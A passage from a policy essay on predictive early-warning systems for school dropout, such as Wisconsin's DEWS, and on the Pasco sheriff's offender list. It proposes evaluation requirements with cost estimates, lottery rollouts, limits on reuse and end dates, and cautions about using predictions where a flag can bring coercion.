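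In a related program, the sheriff's office used a simple algorithm to name "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. Deputies went to their homes and looked for reasons to fine the family, such as long grass or a missing house number. In December 2024 the office settled a lawsuit and admitted that these checks had violated the Constitution, according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the families' lawyers. The lawsuit concerned this program, not the list based on school records. A separate Justice Department settlement with the school district did not directly address the policing program, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*.

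### What to require, and what it would cost

The three cases suggest requirements that go beyond the disclosure rules in most current laws. The table gives rough costs for a state like Wisconsin, where DEWS scored about 225,000 students in four grades. If 11% were high-risk, schools would have about 24,750 students to review. The estimates assume that an analyst costs $3,000 a week and school staff cost $50 an hour.

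| Requirement | Work involved | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with a simple rule and with choosing schools | Four weeks of analysis | $12,000 once |
| Publish error rates by group | Two weeks of analysis a year | $6,000 a year |
| Name the help and provide enough of it | A ten-minute conversation with each flagged student | $206,000 a year |
| | Or tutoring at $1,500 per flagged student | $37 million a year |
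| Record who acted on flags | Two minutes per flagged student, twice a year | $83,000 a year |
| Introduce the system by lottery | Four weeks to design the lottery, then later analysis | $24,000 in total |
| Limit reuse and set an end date | Legal drafting and public reviews | $30,000 over six years |

**The state should compare the model with simpler methods.** It can take a past class whose outcomes it knows and flag the same number of students using the model, a rule based on absences and test scores, or enrollment at the schools with the lowest graduation rates. The last method is included because funding those schools may work as well as targeting individuals. If the model finds 33 future nongraduates and the rule finds 31, the state should probably use the rule, which staff can check by hand. Nevada has compared how stable its score and direct certification are, but it also needs to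 know how many nongraduates each one finds.

**The state should publish errors by group every year.** For each group, it should report how many nongraduates the system missed, how many of its flags were wrong, and how often students with a given score graduated. It needs all three because they can conflict, as they did for DEWS. Testing should also be compulsory, so that a state can't avoid publishing problems by not testing for them.

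**Public bodies should fund the help first.** If a state has money for 5,000 tutoring places, it should flag about 5,000 students for tutoring, not 24,750. Pasco's first absence flag covered 28% of students, more than its schools could handle. At $1,500 a place, the $20 million that Wisconsin's agency requested in 2011 would have paid for about 13,000 places, enough for a little over half of the high-risk students in this example.

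For each flagged student, staff could record in the software what help the student got and whether the student would have got it without the flag. Some answers would be guesses, but Wisconsin would still have learned much more from them than it did from its login records. The work would take the average district four hours a year, which is manageable.

### Building a test into the launch

A state rarely has enough trainers to start everywhere at once, so it can draw lots to decide which schools go first. The schools still waiting then provide a fair comparison. A one-year wait is enough to measure effects on absences and course failures, as in the EWIMS trial. Measuring effects on graduation takes much longer, because eighth graders need nearly five years to finish high school, and few states would withhold a promising system from half their schools for that long.

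Delaying a system that works harms students. If high-risk labels produced 60 more Wisconsin graduates a year, as in the earlier example of a 1-point effect, withholding them from half of the students would mean about 30 fewer graduates from each class. But if the labels don't work, a statewide launch would waste counselors' time without anyone finding out.

A lottery among students can test whether a high-risk label changes graduation rates without making any school wait. About 13,000 eighth graders in the four Wisconsin cohorts were labeled moderate-risk, and the state could have moved a random half of them to the high-risk list. The smallest effect on graduation it could then have reliably detected is about 2 percentage points, compared with 9.7 points in the study that used the cut-off.

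This would have added about 1,600 names a year to the eighth-grade lists without removing anyone. The state should tell schools that it chose some of the names by lottery among students whose predicted risk was too close to the cut-off to classify reliably. The test would measure only the label's effect on students near the cut-off, so a state would still need to compare schools to learn whether the whole program helps. The same software could also randomize explanations.

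### Limits on reuse and an end date

A written list of permitted uses would have affected Nevada and Pasco differently. Nevada's new use of the score could be legitimate, but the state should have had to test the score again for that purpose, including on younger children, and estimate how much each district's funding would change from year to year. The rules should prohibit schools from sharing the scores, or the records collected to produce them, with police for predicting crime. Schools could still report an immediate threat.

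Limits of this kind have drawbacks. Nevada avoided building its own measure by using existing scores, and repeating the tests for every new purpose would delay useful ideas as well as harmful ones. But schools can start using predictions for new purposes without formally deciding to, as Racine's schools did with DEWS labels.

An end date would force the state to decide whether to continue the program. The state could hold a first review after two years, using the records of what staff did. If most flagged students got no help beyond what they would have got anyway, it should fix the program or close it without waiting for graduation data. A second review after six years could cover graduation. The first eighth graders DEWS scored were due to graduate in 2017, so Wisconsin could have held that review in 2018, five years before it took the scores offline.

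The reviewers should set the standard of evidence according to the cost of the help a flagged student receives. Requiring statistical significance alone could end a cheap system with a small benefit that was hard to detect. If tutoring costs $1,500 per student and raises the chance of graduating by 1 percentage point, each extra graduate costs $150,000. If it raises the chance by 5 points, each costs $30,000. A ten-minute conversation costs about $8, so even if it raises the chance by only a tenth of a point, each extra graduate costs around $8,000.

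### Should governments use these systems at all?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that any system for making decisions about people based on machine-learning predictions of their future is illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. They call this use of prediction "predictive optimization". Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but the researchers find that the flaws cancel out the promised benefits and are hard to fix with better technology.

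The version published in 2024 draws on a review of 387 reports, articles and other sources. In it, Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning when judged by the benefits that developers promise. They also turned their seven critiques into 27 questions, which *AI cannot predict the future* offers to campaigners for challenging a system and to developers for checking their own.

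Much of the evidence from schools supports critics of predictive models. One of their central objections is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision, and DEWS ranked students fairly well for years without clear evidence that this helped anyone. The best US trial result came from EWIMS, which flags students by fixed rules, so it isn't evidence that trained models help. A state that accepted all of the critics' objections could still use an indicator system like EWIMS.

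Without risk predictions, schools still have to decide whom to help, and staff make mistakes too. Guatemalan schools, for example, overestimated boys' risk of dropping out. The list that seems to have corrected this cost about 23 cents per pupil. A prediction that cheap, used to offer support, can be wrong quite often and still be worth having, provided that a wrong flag does little harm.

Developers can't fully justify a system in advance. They can test its accuracy on old records, but they can't find out whether it changes what counselors do until counselors use it. If the state starts with a small randomized trial that has an end date, it has to justify only the trial at first. For a flag that leads to a phone call or an offer of tutoring, that seems more reasonable than either a ban or a permanent statewide system.

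The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. *Against Predictive Optimization* shares all four of its authors with *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which was also coauthored by Juan Carlos Perdomo, who led the DEWS evaluation. Both groups are interested in what happens after a prediction. They differ mainly over who should bear the consequences of uncertainty while the evidence is missing.

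### When a flag can bring force

The same questions about simple rules, staff capacity and unequal errors apply to child protection, benefits and policing, but the acceptable error rate is very different. In the earlier example of 1,000 Wisconsin eighth graders, 77 of the 110 students labeled high-risk graduated on time. If each label leads to a ten-minute conversation, those 77 false alarms take about 13 hours. If a benefits office used equally inaccurate flags to stop payments for suspected fraud, 77 innocent families would lose income.

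Wrongly flagging someone also does more harm when a flag can lead to a police visit or an investigation. The agency should then worry at least as much about people it flags wrongly as about those it misses. A higher false positive rate for one group directly harms that group, so a gap like the one Wisconsin found in 2021 would be a strong reason not to launch such a system.

A school's model looks less accurate when the school successfully helps the students it flagged. Police data can have the opposite effect and make a bad model look accurate. Deputies who keep visiting a flagged family are more likely to find something to write down, and if the police count those records as evidence of offending, the prediction will seem to have come true. The same can happen in child protection when a model predicts whether a child will enter foster care, because that depends partly on the agency's own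 decisions.

Evaluators need an outcome that the agency doesn't produce itself. The Colorado child protection trial measured hospital visits and found some evidence that children did better when social workers could see a risk score. This is a good reason not to reject every prediction in a coercive service. But the workers already had to decide about every reported family, so the trial doesn't support using scores to seek out families nobody has reported.

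People who face coercion also need notice, the evidence against them and a chance to appeal before they lose anything. Appeals are a stronger check here than in schools, because people know when their payments stop.

Before using a model to guide coercive action, an agency can calculate the scores without showing them to staff, then check how many of the flagged people did what the model predicted. This test can't show whether acting on the scores would help, but it can reveal that the model is mostly wrong before anyone loses a payment or gets a visit from a deputy.
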